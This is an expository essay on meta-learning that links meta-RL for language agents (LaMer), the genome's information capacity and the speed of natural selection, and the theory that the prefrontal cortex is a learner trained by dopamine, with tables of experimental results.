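Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, supplied the incentive deliberately. They trained language models to play games and do simulated online shopping by meta-reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for learning over several attempts. Earlier researchers had trained recurrent networks this way. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at the same problem. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, and it reads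 its notes before trying again. Its weights don't change between attempts. Training maximises

total reward = first attempt + 0.6 × second attempt + 0.36 × third attempt,

so a failed attempt can still pay off if it uncovers something that helps later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives no credit for that.

Their main model was Qwen3-4B, which is small, with 4 billion parameters. These are the percentages of problems it solved within one, two and three attempts, compared with the best ordinary method they tested:

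| Task and training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes), ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper, ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping, ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Online shopping, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and shopping, LaMer's agent did worse at first and much better by the end. This is roughly the trade-off Byrnes had in mind between starting out competent and being able to learn, and changing the reward shifted the balance towards learning. Pretraining had not made this small model good at learning from its own mistakes. Before LaMer's training, asking it to reflect on its failures hardly helped. Its Minesweeper score rose from 5.5% on one attempt to 9.8% within three, compared with a rise from 4.5% to 8.6%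 with a plain prompt.

Some of LaMer's gain may come from variety rather than learning. Ordinary training made the agent repeat itself, so its second attempt often failed in the same way as its first. If all boards were equally difficult, an agent with no memory and a 44.1% chance of winning each attempt would win 83% of boards within three tries, more than LaMer did. Real boards differ in difficulty, so the comparison proves little, but a rising score is not enough to show learning.

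A separate test is more convincing. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of the agent with different kinds of memory. The agent solved 69.5% of Minesweeper boards within three attempts when it had only a record of its earlier moves, and 80.5% when it had only its own written reflections. On Sokoban the figures were 34.8% and 56.4%, so the reflections evidently helped. The skill also carried over to related tasks. After training on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulator, LaMer's agent succeeded at an unfamiliar kind, cooling an object and putting it away, 81.0% of the time, against 58.1% for ordinary training.

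Developers can reward learning in a model that already knows a great deal, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because each attempt has to wait for the one before it.

### Solving the problem twice

Byrnes's other objection, that developers would have to solve the central problem of AGI twice, is harder to answer. Suppose a model encounters two claims that seem to conflict, that demand curves usually slope down and that many studies find no unemployment from minimum wages. Gradient descent has to build a subtler understanding into the weights if this happens in training, but the network's activity has to produce that understanding if it happens in use. A person uses one process for both, and can build on the result the next day.

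LaMer doesn't resolve this, since its agent learns for three attempts and then starts over. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limitation. It calls in-context learning a static form of meta-learning because the examples in a prompt never affect the weights.

Amodei replies that the context may be large enough to make a second solution unnecessary. He describes in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter version of learning on the job. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, and he thinks this kind of learning, together with the broad knowledge from training, might be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center". In programming, he says, a new employee may need six months to understand a large body of code, while a model can read it into its context and start work.

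Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of most of what a newcomer has to learn. He hires people to choose clips from his interviews, a task that involves only text, because he can't teach a model to improve over months the way he can teach an employee. His objection is close to Byrnes's doubt about written notes, and programming does look like the case where notes work best.

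Longer contexts would help if the only problem is space. Amodei considers lengthening them a matter of engineering. Patel mentioned reports that models get worse at using very long contexts, and Amodei thinks this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on longer ones. Long contexts also need a lot of memory. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. The 100 million tokens that Patel suggested might correspond to six months of work would need 32 terabytes for a single conversation. Karpathy expects very long contexts to become more practical with sparse attention, in which the model uses only some of the earlier tokens when it processes each new one.

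Even so, he doubts that people learn through a growing context. He compares a day's experience to a context window, and sleep to a process that distils some of it into the brain's connections. As of October 2025, he said, language models had nothing equivalent to that process. He imagined a model that reviews what happened, generates practice material from it and trains a small set of extra weights for each user. This is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was working on it and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

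If developers succeed that way, the weights will keep changing during use, as Byrnes predicted. In Karpathy's version, the changes would come from gradient descent, an algorithm people wrote.

Patel raised the possibility that reinforcement learning spanning many sessions might produce a model that learns for itself what to save and how to use it later, just as pretraining produced in-context learning without anyone designing it. Karpathy was not persuaded, because a model with an empty context always starts again from the same point. LaMer is a small working example of Patel's idea. Its agent learns to write useful notes, but people decided that it should write them and told it when. The method is also harder to use over long lifetimes. LaMer's agent needs only three short games to show whether its notes helped, whereas a model that has to remember six months of work would need six months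 of work, real or simulated, before training could reward it for remembering well.

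## How much of the learner evolution had to store in the genome

The difficulty of getting a learning algorithm like the brain's depends on how much there is to find, whether people write it, a search finds it or pretraining produces it. Byrnes expects people to write it because he thinks it rests on a few general principles. If he is right, the most important thing evolution found was a short program, and people or a modest search could find an equivalent. But evolution may also have accumulated thousands of specialised circuits, such as those that let a foal walk or make a monkey fear snakes. An engineer could not work these out from general principles, and a search would have to get each of them right. Nearly everything evolution has found passes to the next generation through the genome, so the size of the genome limits how much there can be to find.

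### Too small for a wiring diagram

The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds of letter, so each takes two bits to specify, and the whole genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this with the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections (synapses). Stating where one connection goes means picking out one neuron in 10^11, which takes

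log₂(10^11) ≈ 37 bits.

A full list of connections would therefore need 3.7×10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A mammal's genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead. A worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses has a genome large enough to list every connection, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

Whatever evolution recorded about predators, faces or grammar has to fit into the genome's 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for the liver and the immune system. This limit does not show that the learner is simple, because 750 megabytes is an enormous program. Much of the genome may do nothing useful, but *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) starts from the finding that changes to at least 7% of it tend to reduce fitness. At two bits per letter, that 7% holds 49 megabytes,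 as much as the text of 80 books. This is enough room for both a short learning algorithm and a long list of instincts. Ten thousand innate circuits described in 1,000 bits each would take up only 1.25 megabytes, and Byrnes guesses that describing how the regions of the neocortex connect takes hundreds or low thousands of bits.

The number of synapses is also a poor measure of how much information a brain needs to inherit. The figure of 3.7×10^15 bits is the cost of specifying one exact wiring diagram. If many diagrams would work equally well, the genome only has to narrow down the choice:

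bits needed = log₂(possible diagrams ÷ diagrams that work).

A rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours can be written in one sentence, however many neurons there are. Random wiring needs no instructions, although copying a particular random pattern exactly would take a very long list. Zador gives another example of a simple rule, which is to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game. That rule describes an elaborate network by specifying something for it to learn. A small genome could therefore produce a brain whose detail comes from growth or one whose detail comes from learning.

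Counting letters of DNA can mislead in the same way. Peck and Waxman describe a model in which the effect of every letter depends on all the others. An initially random genome of 5 million letters stops evolving after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any single change would then make it worse. Selection now acts against changes at every site, so counting letters gives 10 million bits, although almost the whole sequence is still random. Real genes interact less than this, but they do interact, so the 49 megabytes are only a rough guide. Cotra's genome anchor, which allows one parameter per byte of the genome, may be too high for a similar reason.

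### Why so much behaviour might be innate

A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt from birth. Zador argues that even a very clever learning algorithm could not learn these abilities from so little experience, so most of what such animals do must come from circuits specified in the genome. In one of his best examples, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The pups cannot have copied the design from their foster mothers, but they might still have learned some of it by practice if they inherited a preference for a certain kind of burrow rather than the skill of digging it.

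Selection should favour innate ability when all else is equal. Zador imagines two species that end up equally capable. One performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning. More of the first species would survive that month, and they could breed sooner, so it would outcompete the second. Learning is worthwhile if it leads to better adult performance, or if the environment changes too quickly for genetic evolution to keep up.

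Most abilities probably combine innate structure with learning. Rats have cells in the hippocampus that become active when the animal is in a particular place. These cells form a map the first time a young rat explores outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is therefore innate, but each map depends on where the rat has been.

Zador calls the genome's limited capacity a genomic bottleneck, and he thinks it may improve what animals inherit. A genome that can't store an adult's connections has to pass on compact wiring rules, which are more likely to work in situations that the ancestors never met. Statisticians limit a model's adjustable parameters for the same reason, to keep it from fitting accidents in the data. The neocortex may be built from such rules, since the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, and neuroscientists have long suspected that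 the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit. Zador also notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, so evolution could have given us a longer one. This is weak support for his view, because a genome's length is a poor measure of how much information it contains.

### Passing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label, similar to the molecular tags that guide connections between real neurons. A much smaller network, serving as the genome, takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the weights of the large network.

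The researchers trained the large network on its task for a while, then trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could. They then restarted the large network from the weights the genome network produced. For handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. The genome network is too small to memorise the weights, so the process favours weights that do the task well and follow a compact rule.

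They then measured how well the large network did before any training of its own:

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

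A network with random weights gets 10% accuracy on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to 10%, so the genome network had captured more than the right mixture of strong and weak connections. In a video game, the large network played almost as well from the first episode as a fully trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

Part of this compression is possible because large networks have far more weights than they need. Engineers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of performance. The compression ratios are well short of the roughly 600,000 needed to fit a list of the brain's connections into the genome. But Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method should compress larger networks further, because the labels lengthen only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

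The genome network also did not have to store the overall architecture, including the convolutional layers for the photographs, which people supplied, or the learning algorithm, which was gradient descent. Training passes what the large network has learned back into the genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is Lamarckian. The experiments therefore show that very small genomes for capable networks exist, but not how long natural selection would take to find one.

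In the photograph task, the bottleneck raised the level at which networks started but did not make them better learners. Networks with compressed starting weights improved at the same rate as networks that had reached that starting level from random weights. In the notation used earlier, the outer loop had found a better starting state θ(0) and left the update rule U unchanged.

Transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. A network that started with weights compressed from the digit task learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked much better. Copying all the weights cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and a genome with 92 times fewer parameters did just as well. With only the first layer transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared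 with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Early layers seem to contain features useful for most images, while the last layers are specific to the categories they were trained on.

Experiments with a simulated cheetah also supported Zador's argument. With ordinary training, the cheetah often learned to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. With its weights compressed 4.9-fold, it learned only to run normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed version also adapted faster than a cheetah that started with uncompressed weights.

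Other researchers have changed what the compressed genome stores. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a stochastic version in which the genome stores a range of likely values for each connection. At high compression, this works better than storing fixed values. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) compresses the rules by which connections change during life. These rules are closer to a learning algorithm than starting weights, which are all that the 2024 experiments stored.

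### How fast selection can fill a genome

A genome could also contain less information than it has room for, because selection may not have had time to fill it. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) measured genetic information by how unlikely a result would be by chance. Suppose one copy in 1,024 of some gene is a new variant. With no selection, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of eventually replacing all the others. If selection makes it certain to do so, the population gains log₂(1,024) = 10 bits.

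Selection can only do this if carriers of the old variant leave fewer descendants. Kimura found that information accumulates at a rate proportional to this loss of fitness. Assuming a standard rate of evolution, he estimated that about 10^8 bits had accumulated in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when many of the main animal groups appear in the fossil record.

Robert Worden derived a similar limit in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) and defends it in a postscript published in 2022. If each pair has N offspring on average, the information expressed in the traits of the species can grow by at most about

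log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

In a population of constant size, an average of two offspring per pair survive to replace their parents. If each pair has four offspring, selection can choose half of them, which adds at most one bit of information per generation. If each pair has 16, selection can choose an eighth, which adds at most three bits. All the traits of the species share this total, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. The limit applies to long-run averages, so a lineage that had switched off its eyes, as moles might, could regain them quickly if the genes were still there. Worden says that his mathematics is not rigorous and that an overlooked complication might change the result, though he expects any change to be small.

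At one bit per generation, 10^8 generations would give

10^8 bits ÷ 8 = 12.5 million bytes,

or about 12 megabytes. This is the same as Kimura's total and a quarter of the 49 megabytes from counting DNA letters. Even if only 1% of it concerned the brain, that would be a million bits, enough for 1,000 circuits of 1,000 bits each. So this limit, too, leaves room for many specialised circuits.

The limit of one bit per generation matters more for recent evolution. The human brain has grown greatly over the past 2 million years, or about 100,000 generations of 20 years. Our ancestors could have gained at most 12.5 kilobytes of information in that time. Worden concludes that the new design information in the human brain must be very small compared with what earlier mammals had accumulated. Zador also suspects that going from a mouse's intelligence to a human's is a small step, because he knows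 of no principle of brain function that humans have and mice lack.

Worden's limit of one bit per generation may be far too strict. The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction lets a population gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 10^8 bits, that is about 10,000 bits. His model assumes that every good letter of DNA adds the same amount to fitness whatever the other letters are. Worden calls this assumption absurd, since a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one of its enzymes does not work. Yudkowsky used Worden's limit in a blog post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. A later summary, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, says that the result does not seem to agree with a computer simulation.

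Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound that helps to explain the disagreement. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes away from what mutation and chance would produce. In their models,

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

Here N is the size of the population, not the number of offspring. C measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. The limits of Kimura and Worden amount to C alone, so the new bound can be N times higher.

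A population can approach the higher bound only if selection on each gene is weak. For a new variant to take over in a single generation, selection has to ensure that every parent carries it, and most of that selection affects how fast the variant spreads rather than whether it does. Under weak selection, a variant's frequency changes mostly by chance, and selection slightly shifts the odds of where it ends up. Small shifts at many genes can add up to a lot of information. In one simulation of 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, each gene held only 0.088 bits, but together they held 88 bits.

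In an example from Hledík and colleagues, an effective population of 10,000 with k = 2 and C = 0.03 allows 600 bits per generation, or 75 megabytes in a million generations. They think it unlikely that evolution went this fast, because some selection is strong and selection sometimes reverses direction, undoing earlier progress. But the same rate would allow 7.5 megabytes over the past 2 million years instead of 12.5 kilobytes, so we can't conclude from the speed of selection that human brains differ from those of other mammals in only a few details.

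### A simple learner or many evolved priors

The genome's capacity and the speed of selection don't show how complicated the learner is, so the same biological evidence fits two views. One is that animals' ability to learn comes mostly from a general learning algorithm, to which the genome adds some rewards and reflexes. The other is that animals learn well because evolution has given them many priors, which are built-in assumptions about particular things such as faces, falling or the movements of prey.

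| | Simple general learner | Many evolved priors |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers have to find | A short learning algorithm | Many separate biases, or data that can replace them |
| What happens when they train a good general algorithm from scratch | It learns about as efficiently as an animal, even on unfamiliar tasks | It needs much more experience than an animal, above all for tasks that evolution prepared animals for |
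| Where automated search would help most | Finding the learning rule | Finding architectures, starting weights and training environments |

The two readings differ mainly in emphasis. Byrnes accepts that people have instincts, but thinks an AGI can do without most of them. Zador stresses instincts, but also thinks the bottleneck favours generic circuits. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that species whose genomes are small relative to their brains should depend more on learning after birth and have more reusable circuits. If so, each reading could be right about different animals, and the simple learner would describe humans better than spiders.

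The best evidence for a general learner is that people can learn skills too new for evolution to have prepared them for. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or 250 generations, and for most of that time few people could read. Selection had little opportunity to build circuits for reading, let alone programming, yet people learn both. They must be using a general ability or older priors that happen to fit. Sutskever's complaint that current models generalise much worse than people is harder to interpret, because either a worse learning rule or a lack of evolved priors could explain the gap.

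*Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) describes an experiment in which selection did not build in an answer that learning could supply. The experiment used genetic programming, in which simulated evolution breeds computer programs. In some versions, each program passes its output to a standard learning algorithm, which starts afresh every generation, so nothing it learns is inherited. One task was to judge whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. As the programs evolved, the best program's accuracy after learning rose from 71% to 100%, while its accuracy without learning fell from 71% to 39%. By contrast, programs that evolved without a learner came to solve their task innately.

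That favours the simple-learner reading, but the best programs could be wrong before learning and still win, so early mistakes evidently did them little harm. A newborn gazelle that has to learn to run by trial and error may be killed before it learns. The result fits Zador's argument about the two species, since innate ability matters most where mistakes are most harmful. Animals may therefore have detailed priors for balance and danger but few for recognising local plants.

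Some priors also take more information to store than others. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) trained networks on a parity task and on a task that requires remembering an item and matching it later. With direct training, the wiring for the matching task was consistently harder to compress than the wiring for parity, whatever the size of the modules. When a genome network generated the weights, they stayed compact for both tasks. These are toy tasks, but the results suggest that counting innate behaviours is not enough to work out how much information they take to store.

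Engineers may not have to search for most priors, even if animals have thousands of them. In 2019, Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's abilities in language and reasoning. Language models have since made that judgement outdated, although no one had to give them innate rules of grammar. They needed far more words than any child hears, as the many-priors reading predicts, but developers had enough text to train them. Zador suggested renaming supervised learning "supervised evolution", because training a network has to supply what animals inherit as well as what they learn.

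Replacing priors with data is harder for skills that people rarely record, such as how to shift one's weight on loose ground. For these skills, engineers would need recordings of movement, realistic simulations or a search for good starting networks. A general learning algorithm would reduce the data they need. The genome may not have to contain a finished version of such an algorithm, because it could specify a slower learning system that trains a faster one during life.

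## Whether the prefrontal cortex is a learner trained by another learner

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind proposed that one learning system in the brain trains another. They suggested that the brain chemical dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning and decisions. After enough training, the prefrontal cortex can learn a new task through its own activity, much faster than dopamine could train it. The theory grew out of AI research, but the ability it is meant to explain was first measured in monkeys.

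### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of puzzles. A monkey saw two unfamiliar objects, one covering food and the other covering an empty well, and chose one. Harlow then shuffled the objects' positions and let the monkey choose again. The food stayed under the same object for several trials, and then Harlow replaced both objects with new ones.

The monkeys worked through 344 of these problems, according to Medin (1972). At first they needed many trials to settle on the right object. Over the last 112 problems, they were right more than 90% of the time on the second trial. They could only guess on the first trial, but after that they just had to keep choosing the same object if they had found food and switch if they hadn't.

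Knowing about one pair of objects doesn't help with the next, so the monkeys must have improved at learning itself. Harlow called this acquired ability a learning set. Simple reward learning doesn't explain it, because if each piece of food only makes the chosen object a little more attractive, a monkey should need several trials for every new pair, however many it has seen.

### A network that learns with its weights frozen

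Two groups trained artificial networks to do something similar: Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*. Both used recurrent networks, in which the activity at one step feeds into the next, so the network can remember what has happened. The method is the meta-reinforcement learning that LaMer later adapted for language models:

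1. The researchers pick a task at random from a family of related tasks and reset the network's activity.
2. At each step, the network receives its last action and the reward that followed, along with anything it can currently see, and chooses its next action.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, to increase the total reward over the whole task.
4. After thousands of tasks, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on new ones.

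The answer changes from task to task, so the weights can store only a good way of finding it, while the network's activity holds what it has learned about the current task so far. Language models learn from a prompt in the same way, with text in place of actions and rewards. The network doesn't have to be programmed to explore. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that exploration follows from the goal, since learning about a task early leaves more time to use what was learned.

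The standard test is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each lever pays either 1 or nothing, with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. Suppose a player pulls the left lever three times and gets a reward on the first two pulls but not the third. What the player should now expect depends on which kinds of machine are common.

If each lever could have any probability between 0 and 1, independently of the other, the best estimate for a lever that has paid s times in n pulls is (s + 1)/(n + 2). But suppose one lever always pays 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each pull then provides information about both levers:

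| Results from the left lever | Any probabilities possible: left, right | One lever 90%, the other 10%: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Reward | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.82, 0.18 |
| Reward, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.89, 0.11 |
| Reward, reward, nothing | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.82, 0.18 |

A player who knows that one lever is much better than the other should stay on the left, while a player who believes that any probabilities are possible still has good reason to try the right lever. Harlow's puzzle is the extreme case, in which one option is always rewarded and the other never is, so a single trial shows which is which.

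Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 machines of the independent kind, with 100 pulls on each, and then tested it on new machines. It earned more than two standard methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but less than Gittins indices, the best possible method for this problem. The network's score is slightly inflated because it is an average over the best five of 100 training settings. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed the reward from its input.

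The learned method suited the machines on which the network had trained. Networks trained on machines whose two probabilities added up to one did better on new machines of that kind than networks trained on independent levers, but worse on machines with independent levers. The outer loop had given them a bias that helped only when its assumption was true.

The networks could also learn to give up reward in exchange for information. In one experiment, one of ten levers paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh lever paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which lever paid 5. The network had five pulls. Trying the ten levers one by one until the good one turns up earns 11 on average. Pulling the eleventh lever first and then the good one four times earns 20.55, and the trained network used this strategy.

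Duan and colleagues tested larger machines. These are some of their average total rewards, with their trained network in the last column:

| Task | Random pulls | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins indices | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 levers, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

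The network matched the hand-designed methods on short tasks but did worse on the longest one. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices prescribed by Gittins indices, and it then did as well as Gittins indices. The network could therefore run a better algorithm than the one reinforcement learning had found, which shows that an outer loop can miss a good learner even when its search space contains one.

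### The prefrontal theory

By 2018, neuroscientists had a standard account of how animals learn from reward. Bursts of dopamine signal a prediction error, the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V is the future reward the animal expects from a situation, and γ is a number below one that gives later rewards less weight. A positive error strengthens the connections that led to the action. This kind of learning is called model-free because it makes rewarded actions more likely without representing how the task works.

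Two findings were hard to fit into this account. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex encode recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option, as if the region were running a reinforcement learning algorithm of its own. Dopamine signals also reflect knowledge that a model-free learner shouldn't have. In one experiment, only one of two targets gave monkeys juice, and the targets occasionally swapped roles. As soon as a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other target, before the monkey had tried it again.

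In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, with five co-authors, argued that three premises together account for both findings:

1. The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the deeper brain structures to which it connects, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. This network receives information about recent actions and rewards.
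2. Dopamine prediction errors adjust the connections in this network through model-free reinforcement learning.
3. Animals face a series of related tasks rather than a single task.

Each of the three premises already had support. The new claim was that together they would give rise to a second learning algorithm in the brain, as they do in artificial networks. Dopamine would then drive slow learning across many tasks, while prefrontal activity would carry out fast learning within each one. The theory also explains how the monkeys' dopamine neurons could reflect the swap. The prefrontal network supplies the expected value V, and it has learned that when one target changes, the other does too.

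### What the simulations matched

Wang and colleagues tested the theory by training recurrent networks on tasks that neuroscientists had given to animals or people. They froze the weights before each test, so anything a network learned during the test had to be stored in its activity.

For Harlow's puzzle, the network saw two unfamiliar pictures on a simulated screen and chose one by turning its gaze. By the end of training, only 14 of 50 networks chose at random on the first trial and almost perfectly from the second trial on. Those 14 improved over training much as Harlow's monkeys did, but the published learning curves average only their results.

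After first doing better than chance, the successful networks typically took another 4,875 problems to reach their best performance, about 14 times as many as Harlow's monkeys saw altogether. The true ratio may be higher, because 32 copies of each network trained in parallel. This suggests that the theory leaves out much of what makes monkeys learn quickly, but it doesn't refute the theory, because the monkeys already had evolved brains and a lifetime of handling objects.

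Another simulation concerned how fast to learn. A simple learner updates its estimate V of an option after each reward r by

V ← V + α(r − V),

where α is the learning rate. Starting from V = 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.55 if α is 0.1 and to 0.75 if α is 0.5. A high rate is better when payoffs change often, because old results soon stop being useful. In an earlier experiment, people had learned faster when the better of two options kept switching than when it stayed the same. The simulated network did this too, and about 37% of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. Its behaviour corresponded to learning rates thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 that governed its weights during training, which shows how different the learned algorithm was from the one that produced it.

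The two-step task tests whether a learner takes into account how its actions lead to rewards. Action A usually leads to room 1 and occasionally to room 2, while action B does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. Suppose a player chooses A, ends up in room 2 and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A. A learner that takes the layout into account switches to B, because B leads to room 2 more often. In Wang and colleagues' version, each action led to its usual room 80% of the time. If room 2 is the 90% room, B is rewarded 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and A 26%.

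Rats tend to switch in this situation, and so did the network, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. The network's prediction errors closely followed those of a planner that knew the layout (r² = 0.89). In people, such signals had reflected both planning and model-free learning, but the network's reflected only planning. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that some model-free strategies can imitate planning on simple versions of this task, so their 2018 paper compared the influence of several earlier trials. The pattern ruled out one such strategy.

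The last simulation was based on an experiment in which rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. When experimenters suppressed dopamine as a lever gave a reward, the rats came to prefer that lever less. When they triggered dopamine after the risky lever gave no reward, the rats came to prefer it more. On the standard account, these false signals shifted the rats' preferences by changing their synapses. Wang and colleagues built a network that received the prediction error as an input, and they altered that input in the same ways. The network's preferences shifted as the rats' had, even though its weights were fixed. Dopamine might therefore give the prefrontal cortex information about what has just happened, as well as train it.

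One simple design reproduces an impressive number of results, especially given that Wang and colleagues did not tune it to fit the animals' data. However, they compared only broad patterns, and most of their simulations treated the whole prefrontal cortex as a single uniform network. A more basic problem is that any learner that becomes good at these tasks will tend to switch at the right moments and learn faster when payoffs are unstable. Similar behaviour therefore doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex acquired its skill in the way the theory describes. To test that, experimenters have to interfere with slow and fast learning separately.

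### Blocking slow and fast learning in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, did this with mice. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. The mice licked one of two spouts for water. In some blocks of trials, one spout had a 60% chance per trial of being loaded with water and the other had a 10% chance, while in other blocks the chances were 52.5% and 17.5%. The better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at following recent rewards.

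The researchers blocked slow learning with a light-activated protein that prevents synapses from strengthening but leaves earlier changes in place. They blocked fast learning by activating the region's inhibitory neurons, which briefly silenced the region.

| Intervention in the orbitofrontal cortex | Mice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing synapses from strengthening during 30 training sessions | 5, with 5 controls | The mice took longer to learn to use recent rewards |
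| Preventing synapses from strengthening in trained mice | 5 | No detectable change |
| Silencing the region before about 13% of choices in trained mice | 6, with 5 controls | Recent rewards had little influence on those choices |

This fits the theory, which predicts that changes to synapses matter while the animal is acquiring its way of learning, and that activity matters when the animal uses it. When the researchers silenced the region, the mice fell back on a habitual preference for one side rather than choosing at random. Recordings of the same neurons over many sessions also fit the theory. The region's activity came to represent two of three measures of value more strongly, and its way of representing all three became more stable as the animals' behaviour settled down.

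The experiment supports the separation of slow and fast learning better than it supports the rest of the theory. Hattori and colleagues interfered with synapses but not with dopamine, so they did not test whether dopamine trains the region. The light-activated protein also leaves some kinds of synaptic change intact, including short-term changes that might contribute to fast learning. With five trained mice, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

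The fast learning probably isn't confined to the orbitofrontal cortex either. After the mice made a choice with the region silenced, they largely went back to using their earlier rewards to guide their choices on the next trials. If the record of those rewards had existed only in orbitofrontal activity, silencing the region should have erased it. Hattori and colleagues think that other areas help to store and update values.

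They also trained artificial networks on the same task. Once a spout was loaded, the water stayed until it was taken, so a spout with only a 10% chance of being loaded on each trial had a 65% chance of holding water after ten trials without a visit. The networks learned to go back to the side they had neglected, while the mice mostly stayed with the side that had been giving water more often. The mice may have brought a general strategy to the task and adjusted it, whereas each network learned a strategy for this task alone.

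### Other explanations

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) counts the mouse experiment as further evidence for the theory. It also describes an extension from the same year, in which a network's activity learns from imagined as well as real experience. But most of the findings that the theory brings together have other explanations.

In an older view, one system uses dopamine for model-free learning and another, in the prefrontal cortex, handles planning. This view does not easily explain why dopamine signals reflect the structure of a task. Another proposal is that the prefrontal cortex or the hippocampus represents the hidden state of a task, such as which target currently gives juice, and passes this information to the dopamine system. Other researchers have suggested special mechanisms that raise the learning rate when the world becomes less predictable.

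These proposals are compatible with the prefrontal theory. A region might represent hidden states because dopamine trained it to. The theory has the advantage of explaining all of these abilities with one process, but it is also easier to refute. Wang and colleagues predicted that disrupting dopamine signals while an animal first learns the two-step task would prevent it from learning to plan. If animals learned to plan normally without those signals, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

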